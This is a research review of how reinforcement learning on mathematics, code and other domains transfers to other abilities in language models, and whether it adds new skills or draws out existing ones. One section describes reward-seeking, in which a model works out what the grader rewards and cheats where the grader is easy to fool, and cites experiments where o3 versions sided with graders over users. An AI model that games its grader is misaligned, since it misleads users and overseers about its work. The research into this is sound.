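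Individual models varied widely around these averages. Three of the 18 were models of different sizes that Zhao and colleagues had trained on coding problems the models wrote themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 30.1 points in code and lost 23.3 elsewhere. The 14-billion model gained about 25 points both in code and elsewhere, while the 3-billion model lost 6.3 points in code and gained 2.6 elsewhere. A claim about transfer based on only one of these models would have been misleading.

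In the controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They also repeated the mathematics training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with a different starting model from Meta:

| Starting model | Method | Change in mathematics (points) | Change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
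| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.1 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +4.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.5 | +1.4 |

The gap between the two columns is about five points in every row, and Hu and colleagues conclude that poor transfer is inherent to this kind of training. But the gap measures only how much more a model improved in the practised subject than in others. Mathematics practice made the Qwen model worse outside mathematics and the Llama model better, and both changes were statistically significant. That difference matters more than the similar gaps to someone who wants to know whether practising mathematics helps with other work.

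Hu and colleagues explain their results by the kind of reasoning each domain requires. Mathematics and code both proceed by exact steps, and the model trained on mathematics also improved at code. Neither the mathematics model nor the code model improved on the knowledge-intensive tests, which require "unstructured" reasoning. The third model, trained on knowledge-intensive questions, improved at mathematics but got significantly worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes the elements of exact reasoning, and that knowledge-intensive subjects have too little in common for training in one to help with another.

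Grading problems may instead explain some of the scores. After training on finance, one public model fell from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so the grader probably failed to find an answer in most of the model's replies. When scores are this low, a change after training is weak evidence about medical reasoning.

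### Learning by imitation or by practice

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, also began by comparing public models, in this case more than 20. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas, and the training method predicted which ones had. Models trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some.

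To test this directly, Huan and colleagues trained copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy practised with GRPO and received a reward for each correct final answer. Two others imitated correct solutions by a larger Qwen model, which wrote out long reasoning for one copy and answered more directly for the other. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on three groups of four tests:

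| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating direct answers | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The second group covers science, programming, planning and a medical examination. The third includes conversation, following instructions and recognising invented facts. Reinforcement learning improved the average in every group, but imitation made performance on the third much worse.

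Some of this damage comes from how the model gives its answers rather than from lost knowledge. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect invented information in a text, the copy that imitated long reasoning fell from 35.7 to 2.3 per cent. Random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time, so the copy must often have failed to answer in a form the grader accepted, perhaps because it had learned to write long mathematical solutions to everything. A user would still find the model less useful, but this problem may be much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

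Other researchers have seen imitation fail in a similar way on a narrower task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, a small Qwen model was first trained to imitate 1,000 counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Before this training, it recognised 27 per cent of a separate set of true theorems as true. Afterwards, it recognised none and invented counterexamples to them instead. Further training with RL raised the figure to 65 per cent, even though every training statement was again false. With a reward that also gave partial credit, the model found counterexamples equally well but recognised only 34 per cent of the true theorems.

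Chu and colleagues (2025) compared RL with imitation by training models on two tasks and then changing the rules. One task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to reach a target number, and the other was finding the way through city streets. When the researchers changed the values of the face cards or how the directions were expressed, models trained with RL performed much better than models trained by imitation. Imitation was still useful, because a short period of it before RL taught the model the answer format that RL required.

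#### Why practising on its own answers helps

RL and imitation differ in both the training signal and who writes the text the model trains on. In RL, the model learns from answers it has just written itself, which researchers call on-policy training.

A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* separates the two and concludes that on-policy training accounts for the difference, whether the signal comes from RL or supervised learning. Supervised learning is on-policy when, for example, a model writes several answers to each problem and is then trained on only the correct ones.

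A plausible reason is that a model is already fairly likely to write its own correct answers, so training only has to make them more likely relative to its wrong ones. Another writer's solutions may contain many words and phrases that the model would hardly ever have chosen. Making all of them likely requires larger changes to the model's parameters, which also affect conversation and other tasks because those rely on the same parameters.

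Huan and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside the models. RL changed the model's next-word probabilities much less than imitation did. The words RL affected were often logical connectives such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. They also measured how far the model's internal activity shifted, which on the mathematics tests averaged 8.5 for RL and about 20 for imitation.

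The second measure, the size of the internal change, evidently isn't enough to predict whether the change does harm. On the tasks needing little reasoning, the shift was nearly the same for RL (36.9) and for imitating long reasoning (38.2), yet the RL copy's average score had risen by 7.5 points and the other copy's had fallen by 24.6.

The case for on-policy training is still fairly strong, since it rests on controlled training experiments as well as comparisons of public models. It also means that a common summary of this research, that RL transfers and supervised learning doesn't, needs correcting. But on-policy training doesn't guarantee transfer. Hu and colleagues' three models also learned from their own answers, and two of them got significantly worse outside the subject they were trained on.

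### Which domains help one another

Researchers at MBZUAI, a university for AI research in Abu Dhabi, compiled 92,000 problems in six domains so that they could train models on each domain and test them on all the others. Their 2025 paper, *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning*, describes the results. In the main comparison, they trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

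Training language models in any one of mathematics, code and science also improved their performance in the other two. In the remaining domains, which were logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, models improved only when trained in that same domain.

The result for simulation is surprising because the problems are about code. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the model reads a short program and has to predict its output, or work out the input, without running it. Getting better at writing programs did not make the models better at this, although it presumably would help a person. Yet Zhao and colleagues found that practice on much the same kind of problem improved performance in mathematics. A label such as "code" is therefore a poor guide to which skills two tasks share.

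The MBZUAI researchers attribute the cluster to pretraining. The internet contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so a base model already has knowledge of all three, and a little practice in any one can bring it out. The internet contains far fewer logic puzzles, so the model has to learn those skills during RL. This explanation would fit the similar result in *When Domains Interact*, but it is an inference, because the researchers did not measure how much of each domain was in the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining data. The gains in mathematics may also partly reflect memorisation, because Wu and colleagues found that models in the same family had memorised test questions.

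The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Training only on hard mathematics problems improved performance in mathematics but worsened it on easier tasks in other domains. Cobbe and colleagues' game agents benefited from more varied levels, and a language model may similarly need easy problems alongside hard ones.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) gives a fuller picture with actual numbers. Its researchers first fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-4B on 14 million examples from many domains. Starting from that model, they used GRPO to train five separate copies, one in each of five domains. The table shows how far each copy's scores rose or fell, in percentage points:

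| Practised domain | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Tool use (BFCL v3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Code | +5.6 | +9.1 | +3.9 | −0.7 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | +11.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Following instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | +11.5 | +0.5 |
| Tool use | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +1.9 | +9.1 |

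Mathematics, code and science again form a cluster. Mathematics practice even improved the science score more than science practice did, perhaps because the science test depends heavily on logic and calculation. Practice in other domains helped tool use the least, changing its score by no more than 0.6 points. The researchers point out that the other domains contain no tool calls or multi-turn exchanges, so they don't teach a model to act and then respond to the result.

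The results of training on instruction following are harder to reconcile with the idea that gains carry over to tasks that use similar reasoning. The training tasks were ordinary requests with added conditions that a program could check. The model gained 11.8 points in mathematics, more than it gained from training on either code or science. AIME scores are noisy, but it also gained 9.2 points on the 2025 AIME. Part of the effect may come from general habits, such as reading the question carefully and giving the answer in the required form.

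A model trained on all five domains together scored 60.7 on tool use, compared with 59.1 for the model trained only on tool use. Merging five models, each trained on one domain, gave 61.4. So mathematics training had no effect on tool use by itself, but it seems to have helped slightly when combined with tool-use training. A laboratory that tested each domain separately would miss this kind of benefit. Training on all five domains together took 58 per cent of the computing time needed to train and merge the separate models.

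### Between checkable and open-ended work

Most of the training so far relied on answers that a program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on checkable problems and tested them on open-ended tasks, and also did the reverse. Of these experiments, theirs most directly tests the hope that practice in mathematics, which is easy to grade, will improve work that nobody can grade automatically.

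Earlier comparisons had usually changed the practice questions and the source of the reward together. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of the base model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 questions each, using PPO every time. The questions came from mathematics, from a range of academic subjects or from ordinary conversation. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model, which predicts the replies people prefer. Four of the results, in per cent:

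| Practice questions | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 49.0 | 34.3 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the share of replies that a language-model judge rated better than those of a fixed baseline, adjusted for reply length.

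A model trained on conversation, and never rewarded for correct answers, became almost as good at mathematics as one trained on mathematics. It also gained nearly 24 points in programming. The model trained on mathematics did better on the hardest problems, averaging 14.3 per cent on three years of AIME competitions, compared with 11.7 per cent for the model trained on conversation and 7.7 per cent before training.

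Transfer in the other direction was more limited. Training on mathematics raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9, but another group's model, trained with the same kind of checking on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3. More checkable practice does not seem to raise the score much above 30, whereas training with a reward model and open-ended questions did.

These results may show that transfer is broad, since practice at conversation improves algebra. They could also mean that a base model has so much to gain from learning to answer questions carefully that almost any sensible practice improves its mathematics. Yin and colleagues found that 1,000 practice questions produced most of the gain on checkable tests, which favours the second explanation. They also sorted the model's mistakes on MATH500 and found that reasoning errors had fallen from 26.6 per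 cent to about 20, while format errors were rare even before training. The models therefore reasoned more accurately, but this doesn't establish whether they had learned to do so or had only become more consistent.

The reward model may also have passed on some knowledge of mathematics and logic, because it was trained on a large collection of human preferences and people tend to prefer correct answers. And a judge's preference between two chat replies is very different from an expert's view of a legal strategy. Still, the experiment suggests that developers who want better open-ended work will have to reward it directly, using graders that are less reliable than an answer check.

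### Games and other interactive tasks

All the tasks so far except tool use involve reading a question and writing an answer. In interactive environments, some of them games, a model also has to act, see what happens and adjust.

Rewards in these environments often rise steeply. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), a model practised managing an inventory, planning routes and negotiating. Its average reward rose from 0.41 to 0.90 for inventory, from 0.15 to 0.90 for routes, and from almost zero to 0.47 for negotiation. But the researchers warn that these are scores on practice tasks, so they don't show whether the model learned a strategy or adapted to those particular tasks.

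*CompoWorld* (2026) trained agents in environments that combine several online services. During RL, the average reward rose from about 0.66 to 0.79. On eight outside benchmarks, however, RL raised the average score by only 1.2 points over supervised fine-tuning alone, and the score on one test of banking tasks fell slightly. This suggests that a steep rise in training reward is a poor predictor of gains elsewhere.

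Like the work on SPADE and SIMA 2, these experiments do not cleanly test whether learning to plan in a game improves planning at work. A clean test would give two copies of a model equal amounts of practice, one in games and the other in something unrelated, and then test both on the same realistic tasks.

### Why the results disagree

#### The starting model

Hu and colleagues trained a model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating R1, while Huan, Yin and their colleagues started from base models that had not. A base model can improve in almost every subject just by learning to work through a problem and state an answer, whereas a model that already does this has only narrower improvements left to make. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, but it cannot explain all of it, because the models in *To Mix or To Merge* had already undergone supervised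 fine-tuning on 14 million examples and still showed substantial transfer.

A model also needs some initial ability for practice to work. In experiments on causal reasoning, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on questions at three levels. Questions at the first level are about associations, such as how common lung disease is among smokers. Those at the second are about the effects of an intervention, and those at the third are about what would have happened to a particular patient if they had acted differently. RL carried over to other levels better than imitation did, but only for some combinations of model size and training level. It worked when the model could already reason about such problems reasonably well, and then it reduced errors in the intermediate calculations. One possible reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question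 if all its attempts fail.

#### The "before" score and the index

Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues each used RL to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics, then tested it on the planning benchmark ACPBench. The model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent in the first experiment, a gain of 54.7 points, and from 54.3 to 66.1 per cent in the second, a gain of 11.8. Almost all of the difference between the gains comes from the starting scores, which most likely differ because the two groups presented the questions or read the answers differently. If so, most of the larger gain came from the model learning to answer in a form that the grader recognised.

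The choice of index can magnify such differences. Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the score before training. On other reasoning, the copy that imitated direct answers has an index of 742 and the RL copy has 80, although the RL copy's average score on those tests was higher. The imitating copy had improved little at mathematics, so the formula divides by a small number. Its ACPBench score rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a relative gain of 548 per cent, which outweighs the changes on the other three tests, two of which were declines. If the starting score on ACPBench had been 54.3, the two indices would have been about 20 and 14.

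#### What counts as another domain

Outside the training domain, Hu and colleagues tested models mostly on medicine, law, finance and fact-checking, plus code. Huan and colleagues tested them on science, code, planning, a medical examination and everyday language tasks. An average over such different tests depends on which tests the researchers included and how they weighted them. Hu and colleagues weighted tests by number of questions, so a few large ones can decide the result, whereas Huan and colleagues weighted all tests equally.

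The studies mostly agree that practice in mathematics helps with code, and that tool use and logic puzzles need separate practice. They disagree most about knowledge-intensive subjects. The RL copy in Huan and colleagues' experiment improved only slightly on the medical examination, from 37.6 to 40.2 per cent, but Zhu and colleagues measured a large gain in general knowledge after mathematics practice. There is hardly any evidence specific to law outside Hu and colleagues' work.

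#### Overlap with pretraining

If MBZUAI's explanation is right, apparent transfer from mathematics to science mostly reflects how much science was in the base model's pretraining data. The same experiment, done correctly, could then give opposite results on models with different pretraining data. This may be why Cheng and colleagues got opposite results for Qwen and Gemma.

#### The length of training

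Hu and colleagues tested their mathematics model repeatedly during training and found that the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened throughout the first pass over the 40,000 problems, then levelled off. Yin and colleagues found that scores on checkable tests improved mostly early in training, while conversation scores kept rising with more conversation practice. Both patterns fit the idea that a model first learns general habits that help in many areas, then learns more about its own subject. If so, short experiments will tend to find broad transfer and long ones specialisation.

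### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most belong to the Qwen family. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs took about three hours on eight chips. The largest run in *To Mix or To Merge* used about 10,000 hours of chip time, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could supply in six minutes. AI companies train their frontier models, the most capable of their time, with vastly more RL.

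The evidence on how model size affects transfer is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that, within families of models, gains in the training domain grew faster with size than gains outside it. But Zhao and colleagues' three models show no steady trend, and a few such families are a weak basis for predictions about models a hundred times larger. The causal reasoning experiments suggest that stronger models could benefit from kinds of training that weaker ones cannot use. Yin and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to be conclusive.

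More fundamentally, companies train each frontier model on mathematics, code, tool use, conversation and office work, often in the same run, rather than on mathematics alone. This mixture could largely prevent losses like those Hu and colleagues found, because a little training in each subject keeps the model's behaviour suitable for all of them. Small gains between domains could also add up, as they did for tool use. The question for a frontier model is whether it improves at work unlike anything in its very broad training mixture, and experiments that train on one subject at a time cannot test that.

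The same risks should apply to larger models, such as mistaking a change of answer format for a change of skill, or damaging other abilities through imitation. These risks come from how the training methods work, so a careful developer would check for them at any model size. The exact numbers are unlikely to hold for larger models, as are the findings on whether mathematics practice helps or harms a given subject.

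### What varied training might favour

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

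As a simplified example, suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts, all with one spreadsheet program. A trick that works only in that program can earn a reward in any of those attempts, and so can a general strategy such as checking the result before finishing. If the model instead spreads the same number of attempts evenly over 1,000 programs, a trick that works in only one of them can earn a reward in just ten attempts, while the general strategy can still earn one in all 10,000. Training on many programs therefore strengthens the general strategy far more than any one trick.

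People hope this mechanism will turn a large collection of training environments into broad skill, but it also favours some undesirable strategies. One that works almost everywhere is to work out what the grader rewards and do that, whether or not it is what the user asked for. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A model that does it might do excellent work where the grader is accurate and cheat where the grader is easy to fool.

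An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar conclusion. In it, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the environments are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly linear on a log-log plot. But variety can also favor skills that are useful in many environments and aren't reward-seeking, such as arithmetic. Whether variety mainly produces good general skills or reward-seeking depends on how common each is at the start and how much extra reward it brings. If graders were accurate enough that honest work always scored best, reward-seeking would bring little extra reward.

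Evidence from real models is sparse and conflicting. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of RL and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions with more RL sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single, very different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it casts doubt on how general that result is. Both experiments compared models with more and less RL, whereas a direct test of the prediction about variety would hold the amount of training fixed and vary only the number of environments.

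## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or draws out existing ones

When reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics improves a model's performance in science, the model may have learned a new way of reasoning, or it may only be using abilities from pretraining more reliably, which researchers call elicitation. If RL mainly elicits existing abilities, its benefits could spread widely, because pretraining covers nearly every subject, but they would be limited by the base model's abilities. Longer or better training could take a model past that limit if RL builds new skills.

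### Counting successes over many attempts

To distinguish new skills from existing ones, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems in a test. An ordinary test score cannot make this distinction, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail on the first. If the base model solves a problem within a few hundred attempts and the RL-trained model solves it on the first, RL has arguably drawn out an existing ability. The case for a new skill is stronger when the trained model solves a problem that the base model never does.

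Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 56 of these include no correct attempt. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

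A trained model can win at k = 1 and lose at k = 100. Suppose a test has ten problems and the base model solves each of them on 5 per cent of its attempts. RL raises this rate to 80 per cent on six problems but lowers it to zero on the other four:

| Attempts (k) | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 48 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 99 | 60 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but there are four problems it can no longer solve at all.

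### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment they used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
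|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy came early in training, while the range of problems the model could solve kept shrinking. On the 2024 AIME, a similar trained model solved 19 questions at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four more. The base model was also fairly likely to produce the trained model's solutions itself. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL with verifiable rewards creates no fundamentally new reasoning, and that the base model sets the upper limit on what the trained model can solve.

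A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. Given enough attempts, the base model also overtook the reinforcement-trained model in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

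Lucky guesses become a more serious problem when models get thousands of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, gave a base model and a trained model 8,192 attempts each at every AIME question. The base model solved 93 per cent of the questions and the trained model 83 per cent. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would almost certainly hit any given answer in that many tries. RL makes a model's final answers less varied, which reduces lucky hits as well as real solutions.

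Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, can evidently give a model solutions it would not find by itself. When a Qwen model learned to imitate DeepSeek's R1, its pass@k rose above the base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Wu and colleagues compared imitation with RL using the same starting model and problems. Imitation maintained or widened the range of solved problems on all six benchmarks, while RL narrowed it on four. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, however, imitation damaged other abilities more than RL did.

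### Why the range narrows

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, falls. During training, a model typically attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt is right, its success rate is probably near one in eight, which would make the chance of failing 256 times in a row about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model favour the solutions it already writes most often over rarer ones that other problems need.

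Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RL, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. They then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model normally learns nothing from such problems under GRPO, but they penalised every wrong attempt, which made other responses more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

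A refined version of the method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7. The improvement is three more questions out of 30, and on three other benchmarks the refined method scored within half a point of the base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend what a model can solve beyond the base model's limits, but the measured gain is small.

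### Longer training

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most experiments stop training too early. In ProRL, a 2025 project, NVIDIA researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model unusually long RL training and concluded that its abilities had gone beyond those of its starting model, notably on puzzles where the starting model did badly. Hu and colleagues used the same starting model.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, retested the released models on 3,404 questions. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of its large gains in first-attempt accuracy also disappeared when both models had more attempts. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring points must have different colours, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent, but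 both models reached 100 per cent within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested.

Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. This fits the MBZUAI researchers' explanation that RL has to teach skills that are rare in pretraining data. They also found that RL widened the range of logic puzzle problems their models could solve. The 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 32 attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still finding new solutions at 256, so a stronger base model may give RL more to build on.

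### Problems the base model never solves

The clearest evidence for new skills comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of programming tasks called DELTA. One group of tasks adapts Manufactoria, a game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen the language in pretraining. In one family of problems, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

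Ordinary GRPO failed because every attempt earned zero reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This alone produced almost no complete solutions, but it moved the model close enough to find them occasionally. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent on problems held out from training.

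Practice on another family of Manufactoria problems could replace the partial credit, but only if that family also involved matching patterns. An equally difficult family based on comparing numbers did not help. On a harder family, the model never solved a problem even with partial credit. RL can therefore take a model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance, but in this case it needed task-specific engineering.

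*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) helps to reconcile this result with the elicitation view by pointing out that errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time completes a 20-step solution about four times in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds about one time in eight. It can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

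Studies of what changes inside models during RL support both views. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed which answers a model produced but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. The two studies can both be right because they examined different things. Most of what RL strengthened in the second study was already present in the base model.

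### Rewards that carry no information

Some of the most striking evidence that reinforcement learning draws out existing skills comes from experiments with deliberately bad rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that some models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. A random reward doesn't favor correct answers, so training must have made the models do more of something they already did.

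The effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model family because families differ in what they have already learned. In the *Reasoning or Memorization?* experiments, for instance, the model that improved with random rewards was the one that had apparently memorised test questions.

Answer format can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that their base model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in its reply. They attribute part of the gain from short RL runs to better presentation of answers. These results show that a score can rise without a new skill, but they do not account for the DELTA result. In DELTA, the model had no correct solutions to recall and had to write programs that passed every test.

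### A limit set by pretraining

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, offer a mathematical argument for elicitation. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. Ni and colleagues prove that, if the reward is 1 or 0, the best possible trained model answers a question correctly with probability:

Qa / (1 − Q + Qa)

Q is the base model's probability of answering correctly, and a is a number above 1 that grows as the penalty weakens. If a is 20, training can raise a success rate of 5 per cent to 51 per cent, but it can raise a rate of 0.1 per cent only to 2 per cent, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

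The proof is correct but applies less to real training than it might seem to. A language model almost never gives a possible answer a probability of exactly zero. In their main experiments, Yue, Chen and their colleagues trained without the penalty, which removes the fixed limit. ProRL kept the penalty but periodically replaced the base model in it with a newer version of the trained model. The formula applies again after each replacement, so an answer's probability could rise from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent and then to 29 per cent. The formula also treats every question separately, so it cannot predict transfer, meaning how practice on one question affects performance on another.

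Ni and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. The two operations in the tasks were replacing each character in a short string according to a fixed table and moving the first character to the end. Models whose pretraining included only one-step and two-step replacement problems scored zero on three-step problems, and GRPO did not help. When three-step problems made up 2.5 to 33 per cent of the pretraining data, GRPO improved accuracy on them by 8 to 39 percentage points. Gains on tasks not practised in RL thus depended on whether pretraining had covered something similar.

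The same idea could explain why model families benefit in different subjects. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on a test about drugs, whereas Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points in mathematics and 16.7 on the drug test. But the pretraining data for these models is not public. The Llama model had also already learned to follow instructions, while the Qwen model had not, so the two did not start with equal room to improve.

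DELTA seems to contradict the string experiments, since its model learned to solve problems in a language absent from pretraining. One likely reason for the difference is that the Qwen model was pretrained on a great deal of other code, while Ni and colleagues' models were trained only on strings. The Qwen model was also about 90 times larger. The limit probably depends on whether pretraining taught useful component skills, rather than on whether it included the exact task.

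### Harder, combined and unconventional problems

Even when RL clearly improves a skill, the gain may not carry far. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used 40 problem generators to test three kinds of generalisation in mathematics:

- **Exploratory:** the model applies a familiar method to a harder case. It practises counting rectangles in an octagon, for example, and then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
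- **Compositional:** the model combines methods it practised separately, such as finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials.
- **Transformative:** the familiar method becomes impractical and the model needs a different idea. Instead of listing every possible word case by case, it might have to count too many and subtract the invalid ones.

The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems for each experiment. Exploratory gains were often large but uneven. On logic-grid puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised difficulty and 53 points at a higher one. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Compositional gains were small even when the model had mastered both methods. On most transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero. On one type, finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy, apparently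 because practising a familiar method made the model less likely to try another.

Composition improved more on DELTA's programming tasks. A model practised writing simulations of balls that bounce in rotating boxes, in moving boxes or under gravity. It then solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined these features in new ways, compared with almost none before training. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining pieces of code is easier than combining mathematical strategies. Even after training, the model again solved almost no transformative problems, such as recognising starting positions that produce perfectly repeating motion.

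Other experiments suggest that a model needs some training in combining skills before RL can extend that ability. In *Composition-RL* (2026), RL on problems made by joining two questions raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to those with three to five parts, but only if supervised fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without them, the model gained nothing from RL, even though it could do each part.

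How well a model combines skills also depends on how the steps are arranged. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. RL helped models solve larger puzzles, including some whose solutions arranged the steps in ways that were new to them. But certain lopsided arrangements remained difficult even when they had no more levels of calculation than easier ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practising the skills separately may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them. A developer who wants a model to run whole research projects would therefore do better to train it on multi-step projects than on coding and data analysis alone.

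### Frontier models and better pretraining

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used 7 billion or fewer. Findings that follow from arithmetic, such as small improvements in each step adding up to large improvements in long solutions, should hold at any model size. DELTA's main result, that RL can make previously unsolved problems solvable, also still holds, because one clear case is enough to show it.

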